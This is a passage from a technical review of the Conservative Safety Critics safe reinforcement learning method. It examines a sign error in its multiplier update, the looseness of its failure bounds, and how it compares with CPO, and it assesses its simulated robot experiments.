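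The update still treats the recorded actions as if they came directly from the policy. It corrects for the difference between the old and new policies, but not for the filter. If the filter removes every leap, the batch contains none, so the update can make leaping less likely only by raising the probability of the actions the robot did take.

The measured failure rate has the same problem, since it describes the policy and filter together. A good filter lowers $\hat p$, which tends to lower $\lambda$ and so reduces the pressure on the policy to become safe by itself. The policy can then come to depend on the filter, and if the filter were removed after training, the agent might fall more often than the training record suggests.

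The critic's Bellman target, by contrast, assumes that the unfiltered policy chooses the next action, so it ignores future filtering. If the filter works well, even an otherwise accurate critic overestimates the robot's risk, because its estimate includes falls that the filter would prevent. Srinivasan and colleagues instead trained their critic on the behaviour of the restricted policy.

The filter also strengthens the conservative penalty, because vetoed actions become rarer in the buffer while the policy still proposes them. Suppose the policy continues to propose the leap 20% of the time, but the leap's share of the buffer falls from 1% to 0.1%. The ratio in the penalty formula rises from 20 to 200, which raises the leap's estimated risk and makes the filter less likely to allow it. A mistaken veto can reinforce itself in this way until the policy stops proposing the action.

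### The multiplier update has a reversed sign

After training the critic, CSC adjusts $\lambda$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues print the update as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big] - (\chi - \hat p)\right)$$

with a step size $\eta$ of 0.04. This formula contradicts their own objective, which requires the usual Lagrangian rule that $\lambda$ rises when the failure rate, here the predicted one, is above the limit. The correct update is

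$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left(\hat p + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big] - \chi\right)\right)$$

After an epoch with 10% failures, a limit of 3% and an average cost advantage of zero, the correct update raises $\lambda$ by 0.0028, which adds 0.28 to the effective weight on cost. The printed version lowers $\lambda$ by the same amount, so the penalty for falling would shrink after an epoch with too many falls. The error appears in both the main text and the appendix of *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*.

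The minus sign in the multiplier's update is probably a misprint that never reached the code, but the published results cannot confirm this. Failures decreased when the researchers set a stricter limit, as expected with a correct multiplier. However, a stricter limit also lowers the filter's threshold, which could reduce failures even if the multiplier moved the wrong way. Anyone implementing CSC from the paper should use the plus sign.

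With the correct sign, overestimating cost can also raise the multiplier $\lambda$, depending on the baseline used for the advantage. If the baseline is the current policy's own average, the advantage is zero on average and has no effect on $\lambda$. If the baseline is the previous policy, as in the paper's analysis of the overestimate $\Delta$, the average advantage can be positive. Suppose the measured failure rate is 2%, the limit is 3%, the true advantage is zero, and $\Delta$ is 0.0002. Dividing $\Delta$ by $1-\gamma$ gives 0.02, so the predicted failure rate is 4% and $\lambda$ rises, even though the robot is within its limit.

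### CSC and Constrained Policy Optimization

CSC's policy update is close to that of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier algorithm from a 2017 paper of the same name by Achiam, Held and colleagues. CPO has the same objective, cost constraint and kind of KL limit. But it has no action filter, so the robot executes every action the policy outputs.

The two algorithms also weight cost differently. CSC adjusts $\lambda$ slightly each epoch, starting from its previous value. CPO calculates a new multiplier for every update, choosing the value at which a linear approximation of the constraint holds. If no permitted step can satisfy the constraint, CPO takes a step to reduce cost without considering reward.

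Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a gradually changing multiplier, using the same type of policy step for both. CPO kept cost close to the limit throughout training, while the gradual multiplier often corrected too much or too little. In one task with the gradual multiplier, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Cost then rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in two simpler tasks, but it could substantially reduce the return. CSC's multiplier also responds slowly, but its filter adds a faster response.

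Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead say the main difference is that CPO replaces the failure constraint with a linear approximation and assumes a continuous cost signal, whereas CSC avoids the approximation and needs only a binary failure signal. Their claim about the approximation is overstated, because CSC's constraint uses the same approximation around the old policy, and its policy step is also linear in the network's parameters.

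The claim about binary signals is partly right. CPO allows any cost function, and Achiam and colleagues used costs of 0 or 1 in their experiments, for example 1 for each step outside a safe zone. But a robot could incur such a cost many times in an episode, which gives the critic far more to learn from than one failure at the end. In all but one task, they also added a learned prediction of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, usually within 20 steps, partly to smooth out the sparse signal.

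That addition is an earlier form of deliberate overestimation. The prediction is never negative, so the cost CPO constrains is at least as high as the real cost. Achiam and colleagues found that this margin almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors. But the extra cost is highest where danger is predicted, while CSC's penalty raises estimates where the policy has moved away from its data.

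## What do the bounds on failures during training prove?

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of failure after every policy update, and another on the total number of failures during training. With the settings from their experiments and their own worst-case assumption, the first limit comes to about 2,800, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The derivation is still useful because it shows what each part of CSC would have to achieve for the guarantee to rule something out.

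### The limit for a single update

Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the true probability that the policy fails in an episode before an update, and $p_{\text{new}}$ the probability afterwards. CSC's constraint on the update uses the measured failure rate $\hat p$ and the critic's estimated cost advantage $\hat A_C$. Lemma 1 restates that constraint in true quantities. With probability at least $1-\omega$,

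$$p_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The expectation is over the states the old policy visits and the actions the new policy takes in them. The sampling error $\zeta$ is the gap between $\hat p$ and $p_{\text{old}}$, $\omega$ is the accepted chance that this gap exceeds its stated bound, and $\Delta$ is the average overestimate of the cost advantage.

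The constraint requires $\hat p + \mathbb{E}[\hat A_C]/(1-\gamma) \le \chi$. Substituting $\hat p = p_{\text{old}} - \zeta$ and $\mathbb{E}[\hat A_C] = \mathbb{E}[A_C] + \Delta$ and moving both errors to the right gives the lemma. A positive overestimate $\Delta$ therefore works like a stricter limit. If $\chi$ is 0.03, $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\Delta$ is 0.0001 and there is no sampling error, the left side can be at most 0.02.

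That left side is only a prediction of the new policy's failure rate, because it uses states the old policy visited. Theorem 1 adds the largest error the prediction can have:

$$p_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \chi + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The second term on the right is the policy-change term. In it, $\delta$ is the KL limit and $\epsilon_C = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}[A_C(s,a)]\big|$ is the largest expected cost advantage in any state. This quantity measures how much the update changes the risk of the robot's next action in the state where that change is largest.

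### Where the policy-change term comes from

The derivation follows the one Achiam and colleagues gave for CPO, which starts from an exact identity:

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{new},\,a\sim\text{new}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

The change in risk is the average extra risk of the new policy's actions, summed over the effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The average should be taken over states the new policy visits, but that policy hasn't run yet, so the agent has to use the old policy's states instead.

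The size of the resulting error depends on how far apart the two policies are. Achiam and colleagues measure this by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the amount of probability that has to move from some actions to others to turn one policy into the other. If the policies choose differently at some step, the robot can end up in different states for the rest of the horizon. The mismatch between the two sets of states is therefore at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $D_{TV}$. Each mismatched state contributes at most $\epsilon_C$, and the sum over the horizon brings in a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

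$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{old},\,a\sim\text{new}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{old}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]$$

CSC limits the average KL divergence to at most $\delta$, and Pinsker's inequality gives $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of these square roots is no larger than the square root of the average, so the average $D_{TV}$ is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying by 2 gives the $\sqrt{2\delta}$ in the policy-change term.

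Up to this point, the result is CPO's worst-case guarantee with $\chi$ as the limit. CSC adds the last step, which uses Lemma 1 to replace the first two terms on the right and introduce $-\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The critic's overestimate is meant to cancel the policy-change term.

### Inserting the numbers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The policy-change term is then

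$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon_C \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$$

The new policy determines $\epsilon_C$, so nobody can calculate it before the update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the worst case $\epsilon_C \le 2$, which makes the term about 2,800. This bound is looser than necessary, because a cost advantage is a difference between two probabilities and therefore lies between −1 and 1, so $\epsilon_C$ cannot exceed 1. Using 1 instead of 2 still leaves the term at about 1,400.

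Most of this comes from the discount factor. The multiplier on $\epsilon_C$ for other settings is:

| Discount factor γ | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 1.27 | 0.127 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 140 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 | 14,100 | 1,410 |

Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 would help a great deal, but the critic would then account for only about the next ten steps, and a robot's fall may become unavoidable more than ten steps before it happens.

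For the bound to stay at or below $\chi$, the overestimate has to satisfy

$$\Delta \ge \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma} + (1-\gamma)\,\zeta$$

With the worst-case $\epsilon_C$ of 2, $\Delta$ has to be at least 28. But if the critic's estimates lie between 0 and 1, an estimated advantage is at most 1 and a true advantage is at least −1, so $\Delta$ cannot exceed 2.

### Why smaller policy steps don't fix it

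Reducing $\delta$ lowers the requirement, but lowering it from 28 to 2 takes a $\delta$ below about 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the value used in the experiments. Each update could then move at most half a percentage point of the policy's probability, averaged over states, instead of seven.

But a smaller step also limits the overestimate. In the proof, both the true and the estimated advantage compare the new policy's average risk with the old policy's. If the step moves only half a percentage point of probability, neither average can change by more than 0.005, so $\Delta$ is at most 0.01, far below 2. In general, $\Delta$ is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$, while the requirement at $\epsilon_C = 2$ is 198 times $\sqrt{2\delta}$. Both shrink at the same rate, so no value of $\delta$ meets the requirement. The condition can be met only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.01.

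For a fixed penalty weight $\alpha$, the overestimate $\Delta$ shrinks faster than the requirement as $\delta$ decreases. In the table formula for the penalty, the overestimate equals $\alpha$ times the divergence $D(s)$ between the policy and the buffer. If the buffer holds only the previous policy's actions and the step is small, $D(s)$ is roughly twice the KL divergence. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, that gives $\Delta \approx 0.01$ after one critic update. Cutting $\delta$ by a factor of 100 divides this overestimate by 100 but the requirement by only 10, so $\alpha$ must be ten times larger to compensate. Older data in the buffer can increase the divergence, and Bellman updates can accumulate the overestimate, but neither can raise $\Delta$ above the ceiling of $\sqrt{2\delta}$.

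Bharadhwaj and colleagues' formula for the smallest sufficient $\alpha$ has the same divergence in its denominator. Without the sampling-error terms, it reduces to $28/D(s)$ at their settings, or about 1,400 when $D(s)$ is 0.02. The largest $\alpha$ they tried was 5. The formula uses the state that requires the largest $\alpha$, so the required $\alpha$ is infinite if the policy hasn't changed at even one visited state.

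### A smaller ε_C in practice

The actual $\epsilon_C$ may be far below 1. It depends on how much the update changes the policy, because the expected advantage in a state cannot exceed the amount of probability that moves there. If the policy moved by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, or seven percentage points, in every state, $\epsilon_C$ would be at most 0.07 and the policy-change term would become

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} = 99$$

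*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same bound more favourably, as keeping training safe because CPO never overshoots its limit by more than a second-order error term. "Second-order" is accurate in the sense that halving a small change to the network's parameters quarters the error. But the term's multiplier is 9,900, so the steps have to be tiny before the error is small.

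For the policy-change term to add no more than one percentage point to the failure rate, $\epsilon_C$ must be below 0.000007. Suppose that in some state the robot is tipping over, and one command saves it while another lets it fall. An update that shifts five percentage points of probability between those two commands gives $\epsilon_C = 0.05$ and a term of 70. $\epsilon_C$ is also a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited. A task without such critical states could have a small $\epsilon_C$, which would make the bound informative, but the agent can't confirm this from its data.

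Several papers criticise the term that CSC inherits. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) examines the equivalent reward bound behind Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 algorithm from which CPO and CSC take their KL limit. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, that bound goes to negative infinity, but the real difference in return does not. TRPO nevertheless performs best with $\gamma$ close to 1, where the bound gives no useful guarantee. The paper proves a replacement that varies continuously with $\gamma$ and becomes a bound on long-run average reward in the limit. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that TRPO's theoretical trust region, the set of policies the agent may move to, shrinks to the old policy alone at $\gamma = 1$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis, notes that its own violation bound also loosens as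 $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless $\delta$ shrinks too.

An algorithm with a loose worst-case bound can still be safe in practice. CPO kept costs close to the limit in its experiments, even though its theoretical guarantee contains the same term. Achiam and colleagues first wrote down an update that penalises policy change enough to guarantee the constraint, but its steps would have been too small to be practical, so they replaced the penalty with a KL limit. CSC makes the same substitution, and its theorem gives the resulting worst case.

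### When the overestimate has the wrong sign

Theorem 1 helps only if $\Delta$ is positive, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume that it is. In the main text they define $\Delta$ for the actions of the old policy, but the proof needs it for those of the new one. The difference matters because CSC updates the policy before the critic, so the critic that guides an update has learned to overestimate the risk of the old policy's actions.

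Suppose every action in the three-action example has a true risk of 0.02, and the estimated risks are 0.001 for the short step, 0.049 for the long step and 0.97 for the leap. If the update moves five percentage points of probability from the leap to the short step, which is just within the KL limit, the true average risk stays the same. The estimated average falls by $0.05 \times (0.97 - 0.001) \approx 0.048$, so $\Delta$ is −0.048.

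If every state is like this one and the robot fell in 10% of the last epoch's episodes, the predicted failure rate is $0.10 - 0.048/0.01 = -4.7$. The update therefore satisfies a 3% limit, even though the true failure rate is still 10%. Lemma 1 still holds, but its right side has risen by 4.8 instead of falling.

Because the penalty exaggerates the danger of the leap, it also exaggerates the benefit of giving the leap up. CSC is supposed to make this kind of update, away from actions with high risk estimates. A critic that overestimates the risk of a policy can therefore underestimate the risk of changing it. A designer could retrain the critic on the proposed policy's actions before accepting the update, so that it overestimates the risk of the change as intended, but each attempt would require more computation.

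### Does the algorithm enforce the constraint?

Lemma 1 assumes that the update satisfies the estimated constraint. Bharadhwaj and colleagues base their argument for this on the action filter, which lets the robot execute only actions with $Q_C(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat p)$. Subtracting a non-negative state value cannot raise the left side, so the estimated advantage is also within the threshold. Averaging over actions then gives the constraint.

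However, the average covers all the new policy's actions, while the filter has checked only those that the old policy proposed and the robot executed. If the filter blocks every leap but the new policy still proposes leaps 15% of the time, the average includes leaps that the check does not cover.

The robot also executes some actions that fail the test, because it still acts when all 100 sampled actions fail. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that this breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is inaccurate. With thresholds as low as CSC's, it probably happens later too.

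Another route to the lemma doesn't involve the filter. Theorem 1 applies to updates that solve the constrained problem, and such an update satisfies the constraint by definition. But CSC takes one gradient step with the current multiplier $\lambda$, which may take many epochs to reach a value that enforces the constraint. CSC then checks only whether the step respects the KL limit. CPO's equivalent check also covers the estimated cost constraint, and shrinks the step if that constraint fails. Adding this test to CSC would be simple, although an agent already far above its limit may find no step that passes.

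### The measured failure rate and the critic's error

Bharadhwaj and colleagues write the bound on sampling error as

$$\zeta \le \frac{C'\sqrt{\log(1/\omega)}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $C'$ a constant. An average of independent samples normally has an error that shrinks with $1/\sqrt N$, and their own proof of Theorem 3 uses the square root. The $1/N$ in Theorem 1 is therefore probably a mistake, and it makes the data look much more informative than they are. For a true failure rate of 3%, the standard error over 100 episodes is 1.7 percentage points. Bringing it down to 0.17 takes 10,000 episodes, whereas $1/N$ would suggest 1,000. CSC estimates $\hat p$ anew in each epoch, so the relevant number is the episodes in one epoch.

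If $\omega$ is 0.05 and the confidence level applies to each update separately, about five updates in a hundred can exceed the stated error. A claim about the whole of training therefore has to account for the chance that any of its updates does so.

Errors in the critic are harder to handle. The theorem represents them only by the average $\Delta$, with no separate term for the network's errors on states and actions it has seen too rarely. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes the same omission in its own bounds and in CPO's. *ProSh* (2025), a method that blocks risky actions with the help of a learned backup policy, argues that trust-region methods offer no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. ProSh's own bound on cost during training includes the approximation error of the backup policy's critic. A designer still has to estimate that error, but can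 see how it affects the bound.

### Which failure probability?

Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the failure probability without discounting, as the chance that an episode ends in failure. The inequality from CPO instead applies to discounted cost, where a failure at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 400 counts as only 0.018.

The gap between the discounted value and the real failure rate is large for the 500-step episodes in the experiments. If a fall is about equally likely at every step, a discounted value of 0.03 corresponds to a real failure rate of roughly 15%. CSC avoids part of this problem by measuring $\hat p$ without discounting, but it still discounts the predicted change from a policy update. An update that adds falls in 10% of episodes, all around step 400, raises the discounted value by only 0.18 percentage points. An undiscounted version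 of the theorem would avoid the mismatch, but its horizon would be 500 steps instead of about 100, and the policy-change term would be even larger. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) proves a comparable limit on training risk and accurately calls the quantity a discounted probability of failure.

That method's bound also covers the behaviour that occurs in training. The method lets a guardian take over when the learner picks an action that a trained expert would be unlikely to choose, and the theorem covers the learner and guardian together. Theorem 1 of CSC covers only the policy without its filter, so it doesn't account for how much safer a good filter makes the robot, or how much less safe a bad one could make it.

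### The total number of failures

A limit on each policy still allows failures to accumulate forever. At a constant 3%, a robot may fall 300 times in 10,000 episodes. Theorem 3 therefore lets the limit shrink as training goes on. If $\chi_t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ at episode $t$, then the total number of failures by the time the agent has collected $T$ transitions is

$$\text{Reg}_C(T) = O\big(\sqrt{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,T}\big)$$

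where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor. Four times as much experience would bring at most about twice as many failures, so the failure rate would approach zero.

The proof adds up Theorem 1 over all episodes, with one policy update after each. The sum of the limits alone is proportional to the square root of the number of episodes. With $\chi_t = 0.3/\sqrt t$, for example, it reaches about 60 after 10,000 episodes. The factor $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T}$ comes from the sampling errors, because the proof assumes each state-action pair has its own error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to that pair.

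What remains is the sum of the policy-change terms minus the sum of $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The proof drops it. That is legitimate only if the overestimate outweighs the policy-change term over the whole of training, which is the condition that was out of reach above. Otherwise each episode can add a constant amount, and the bound on total failures grows in proportion to the number of episodes. (Theorem 2, on how fast the return converges, relies on the same condition.)

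The theorem also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, which is an equally serious restriction for a robot. Joint angles and motor commands are continuous, so $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is infinite. Dividing them into a grid doesn't help much, because the four-legged Laikago robot in CSC's experiments has 18 degrees of freedom, and ten values for each make $10^{18}$ states, before counting speeds or actions. Ignoring the constant, $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T}$ is smaller than $T$ only once the number of transitions, $T$, exceeds the number of state-action pairs, and until then the theorem allows a failure at every step.

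The experiments also use a fixed limit $\chi$ rather than a shrinking one. In the example, $\chi_t$ is 0.003 at episode 10,000 and the filter's threshold is at most 0.00003, so nearly every action the robot took would be an exception to the filter.

### What Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede

The CSC paper never claimed that the method prevents all failures. The agent learns what failure is from a binary signal, so an agent that starts without data has to fail a few times before the critic can predict anything. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Ma argue that a group of methods that includes CSC cannot avoid all failures during training, because these methods learn by contrasting safe runs with unsafe ones. They report that such methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs on a simple simulated pendulum.

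CSC's experiments also include a limit of $\chi = 0$, and the robots failed quite a few times under it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mainly blame the critic's errors early in training, which they say the theory cannot account for precisely. They also say that a bound on the probability of failure limits the number of failures without making it zero. This cannot by itself explain failures at $\chi = 0$, because an event with a probability of zero would never occur, so the true probability must have been above the limit.

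Increasing the penalty weight does not solve this problem, because the filter may then reject every action, as *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* warns. The paper also says that CSC will fail without further assumptions on tasks that are hard to solve at all, for example because the robot is unstable. It suggests starting such robots on easier tasks.

### What is left, and what a real guarantee costs

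The inequality inherited from CPO holds when cost advantages are exact and cost is discounted. The discounted cost of a policy that satisfies the constraint and stays within the KL limit then cannot exceed $\chi$ by more than the policy-change term. Even if this bound is loose, it supports taking small steps and leaving a margin for error. CSC's way of creating that margin has weaker support, because the penalty makes $\Delta$ positive for the policy the critic was trained on but can make it negative for the next one. At the published settings, Theorem 1 gives no usable limit on failures, and Theorem 3 gives none for a robot with continuous states.

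Methods with stronger guarantees require more from the designer. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that, with a chosen level of confidence, the safety constraint holds in every episode of training. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if a known fallback policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over immediately. The proof requires that fallback policy and a well-calibrated model of the environment, meaning one whose stated uncertainty covers its errors. The factor that sets the amount of pessimism contains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a long horizon is a problem here too, though it makes the agent more cautious instead of making the bound meaningless.

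Luo and Ma aim for zero failures. Their agent learns a barrier certificate, a function that is non-negative at the starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and stays non-negative from one step to the next while the certified policy is in control. Under that policy, the agent therefore never reaches an unsafe state. The method had no violations on simulated tasks with two to four state variables. It needs an initial safe policy, a description of the unsafe states and, again, a calibrated model. Luo and Ma say that how to obtain a model with proven calibration is an open question, and they approximate one with several networks trained from different random initial weights.

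CSC needs only a signal that the robot has failed. Anyone who wants to know the failure rate of a robot trained this way has to measure it with the policy and filter frozen. If the robot completes 100 independent episodes without a fall, that rules out a failure rate above 3% with about 95% confidence, but only until the next policy update.

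## How did the original method perform in experiments?

Since the theorems give no usable limit on failures, the case for CSC depends on its experiments, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021. They tested CSC only on simulated robots and reported up to 50% fewer failures during training than with earlier safe-exploration methods.

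### The tasks and the rival methods

In two of the five tasks, a robot has to reach a goal without getting caught in traps. The robot is a simple point in one task and a car in the other. It starts each episode with a health counter of 25 and loses 1 for every step it spends inside a trap. It fails when the counter reaches zero, so driving briefly through a trap does not by itself cause failure.

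In two other tasks, a Franka Emika Panda robot arm pushes a block, 5 cm wide and 10 cm tall, across a table. The arm fails in one task if the block topples, and in the other if the block's centre leaves a 15 by 35 cm rectangle. In the last task, the four-legged Laikago robot earns reward for walking as fast as possible and fails if it falls. Because this task is so difficult, Bharadhwaj and colleagues started the policies from a controller that could already keep the robot standing. CSC otherwise doesn't use this kind of prior knowledge.

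Episodes last 500 steps unless the robot fails earlier. In the main experiments, the agent learns only whether it has failed, and each result comes from four training runs with different random seeds.

CSC had four rivals:

- **TRPO**, with no safety constraint. Bharadhwaj and colleagues chose it over another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, because it learned slightly faster and failed slightly less often in the point-robot task.
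- **TRPO with a failure penalty**, which subtracts 10 from the reward when the robot fails.
- **CPO**, which constrains expected cost in each policy update.
- **An ensemble of 20 safety critics**, adapted from Leave No Trace, a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues. The critics tend to disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

### Fewer failures, mostly early in training

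Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that CSC failed less often than the methods it was compared with and earned comparable or higher reward, even compared with unconstrained TRPO. CPO and the ensemble also eventually brought failures close to zero, but CSC did so much earlier. Its advantage is therefore mainly that the robot fails fewer times while learning.

The size of that advantage is hard to establish because the results are all plots, with no table of failure counts. The 50% figure is a best case, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't say which task or competing method it comes from. They also don't say whether it refers to failures over all of training or to the failure rate at some point during training.

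The failure limit, $\chi$, in these runs is uncertain. The caption to the main comparison, which covers four tasks, gives it as 0.03 and refers to an appendix for detailed results. The appendix caption, which covers all five tasks, gives 0.05. Either the appendix shows a separate set of runs or one of the captions is wrong. Over 500 episodes, the two limits would allow an average of 15 and 25 failures, respectively.

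In CSC's runs with different limits, the failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the limit. If the limit was 0.03 and the rate stayed above it until then, the robot failed more than 15 times before it was as safe as intended, which would be a lot of falls for a real Laikago.

Four runs per method can be enough to show a difference if it is large. If CSC were no better than a rival, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four of its runs had fewer failures than any of the rival's four. If the two methods' failure counts overlapped, the evidence would be much weaker. Bharadhwaj and colleagues call the reduction significant, but they report neither a statistical test nor the failure count for each run.

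### Labelled data and a continuous signal

In one of two further tests on the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues put 1,000 transitions, equivalent to two full episodes, in the replay buffer before training and marked each as safe or unsafe. All the methods then failed less often, and CSC made particularly good use of the data. They attribute this to the conservative penalty, which comes from CQL, a method designed for recorded data.

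The labels, however, marked a transition as unsafe if the car was inside a trap, whereas the usual failure signal stays at 0 until the car has spent 25 steps in traps. A safety critic could therefore learn where some traps were before the car had ever failed. An ordinary critic could learn this too, but the test didn't include one. It is also unclear how TRPO and CPO used the transitions, because both normally train only on fresh data.

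The other test replaced the binary signal with a penalty each time the car entered a trap. This made the task easier, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge, because the critic received warnings well before a failure. It also made the comparison with CPO fairer, since they had criticised CPO for assuming a continuous cost. CSC still had fewer failures than the other methods, so the sparse signal cannot fully explain its advantage over CPO, at least in this task.

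### Was it the overestimate or the filter?

CSC combines a Lagrangian policy update, an action filter and a conservative critic. None of the rivals differs from it in only one clearly described respect:

| Method | How failures affect the policy update | Action filter | Safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Only through lost reward | No | None |
| TRPO with penalty | Fixed penalty of 10 | No | None |
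| CPO | Cost constraint | No | Ordinary |
| Ensemble | Not described | Apparently | 20 critics |
| CSC | Lagrangian | Yes | Conservative |

When CSC has fewer failures than CPO, for example, the reason could be the filter, the penalty or both. Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't report two additional runs that would have helped to separate these effects. The first is a plain Lagrangian method, with an ordinary critic and no filter, which would have shown the combined effect of the filter and the penalty. The second is CSC with the penalty weight $\alpha$ set to zero, which would have shown the effect of the filter alone.

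The filter probably matters, since Srinivasan and colleagues prevented many falls with a filter and an ordinary critic. Their work appeared at about the same time as CSC, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention it but don't include it in their comparison.

CSC's filter also intervenes more often than its algorithm listing implies. In the listing, the loop stops at the first action whose estimated risk is within the threshold. But according to the main text of *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, in practice the loop runs 100 times and the agent executes the action with the lowest estimated risk, even if that estimate is above the threshold. Taken literally, this means the filter intervenes at every step and the threshold never affects the choice. The limit $\chi$ can then influence training only through the multiplier $\lambda$, so the drop in failures under stricter limits suggests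 that the wrong sign in the printed update of $\lambda$ was a misprint.

Performance was nearly identical with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which is the only direct evidence about the effect of the penalty's strength. The penalty may contribute little, with most of the benefit coming from the filter, or a weak penalty may already provide the full benefit.

Because the filter uses only the order of the estimates, we can't tell from the three results what would happen with $\alpha$ at zero. Suppose the robot choosing between a short step, a long step and a leap has the same policy and buffer as before, but the short step now has a true risk of 0.05 and the other two each have a risk of 0.02. The short step is the most familiar, so by the table formula it gets the lowest estimate whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.03. All three tested values are above that, so the filter would choose the short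 step with each of them. With $\alpha$ at zero and an accurate critic, it would choose one of the two safer actions, so the penalty increases the risk in this example. If the critic were inaccurate about unfamiliar actions, the same preference for the short step could prevent a fall.

The comparison with the ensemble comes closest to testing the penalty. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the ensemble as the method most similar to their own, with 20 critics instead of the conservative updates, and they used the same values for the settings the two methods share. CSC reached a low failure rate sooner than the ensemble, which suggests that the penalty helps somewhat.

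Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't say how the program combined the ensemble's 20 estimates into one, so it is unclear how strongly this result supports overestimating risk. If the program took the highest estimate, the ensemble also overestimated risk, and the result is evidence for one form of caution over another. If it took the average, the ensemble was closer to an ordinary critic, and the result is better evidence for overestimation itself.

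### Later runs by other groups

Other researchers have since used CSC as a baseline, but in different tasks and with different implementations. The original paper links to videos but not code. CSC's policy update requires a lot of computation. According to *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CSC inherits this drawback from CPO, because both must approximate the Fisher information matrix to limit how much the policy changes.

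*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested CSC for two million steps on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. In one, a point robot drives to a goal past hazards. In the other, it presses buttons in the correct order while avoiding hazards and moving objects. CSC satisfied the cost constraint better than CVPO, another method for constrained problems, but it learned more slowly and performed worse on the task itself. In the original experiments, by contrast, CSC's reward matched that of unconstrained TRPO.

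The set-up may explain part of the difference. Mani and colleagues took CSC's settings from the original paper, but their version updates the policy at every step instead of once per batch of episodes. Their tasks also allow a total cost of 10 per episode, so the critic no longer predicts a probability of failure. They attribute CSC's safety to its filter and don't mention the conservative penalty when describing the method. They, too, report CSC's results as plots. CSC learned considerably faster in a further run where the agent also received a prediction of how many steps away the next cost was.

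Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, came closer to the missing experiment. They built an ordinary safety critic and a conservative one on the same base algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and trained each five times on six tasks. In four of the tasks, a car drives to a goal or presses a button while avoiding hazards. In FetchReach, a robot arm moves to a target without moving too fast or too jerkily, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit. The averages per episode during training were:

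| Task | Cost limit | Cost, DDPG alone | Cost, ordinary critic | Cost, CSC | Reward, ordinary critic | Reward, CSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 6.60 | 6.56 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 7.54 | 8.65 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 5.12 | 5.48 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 2.48 | 6.45 |
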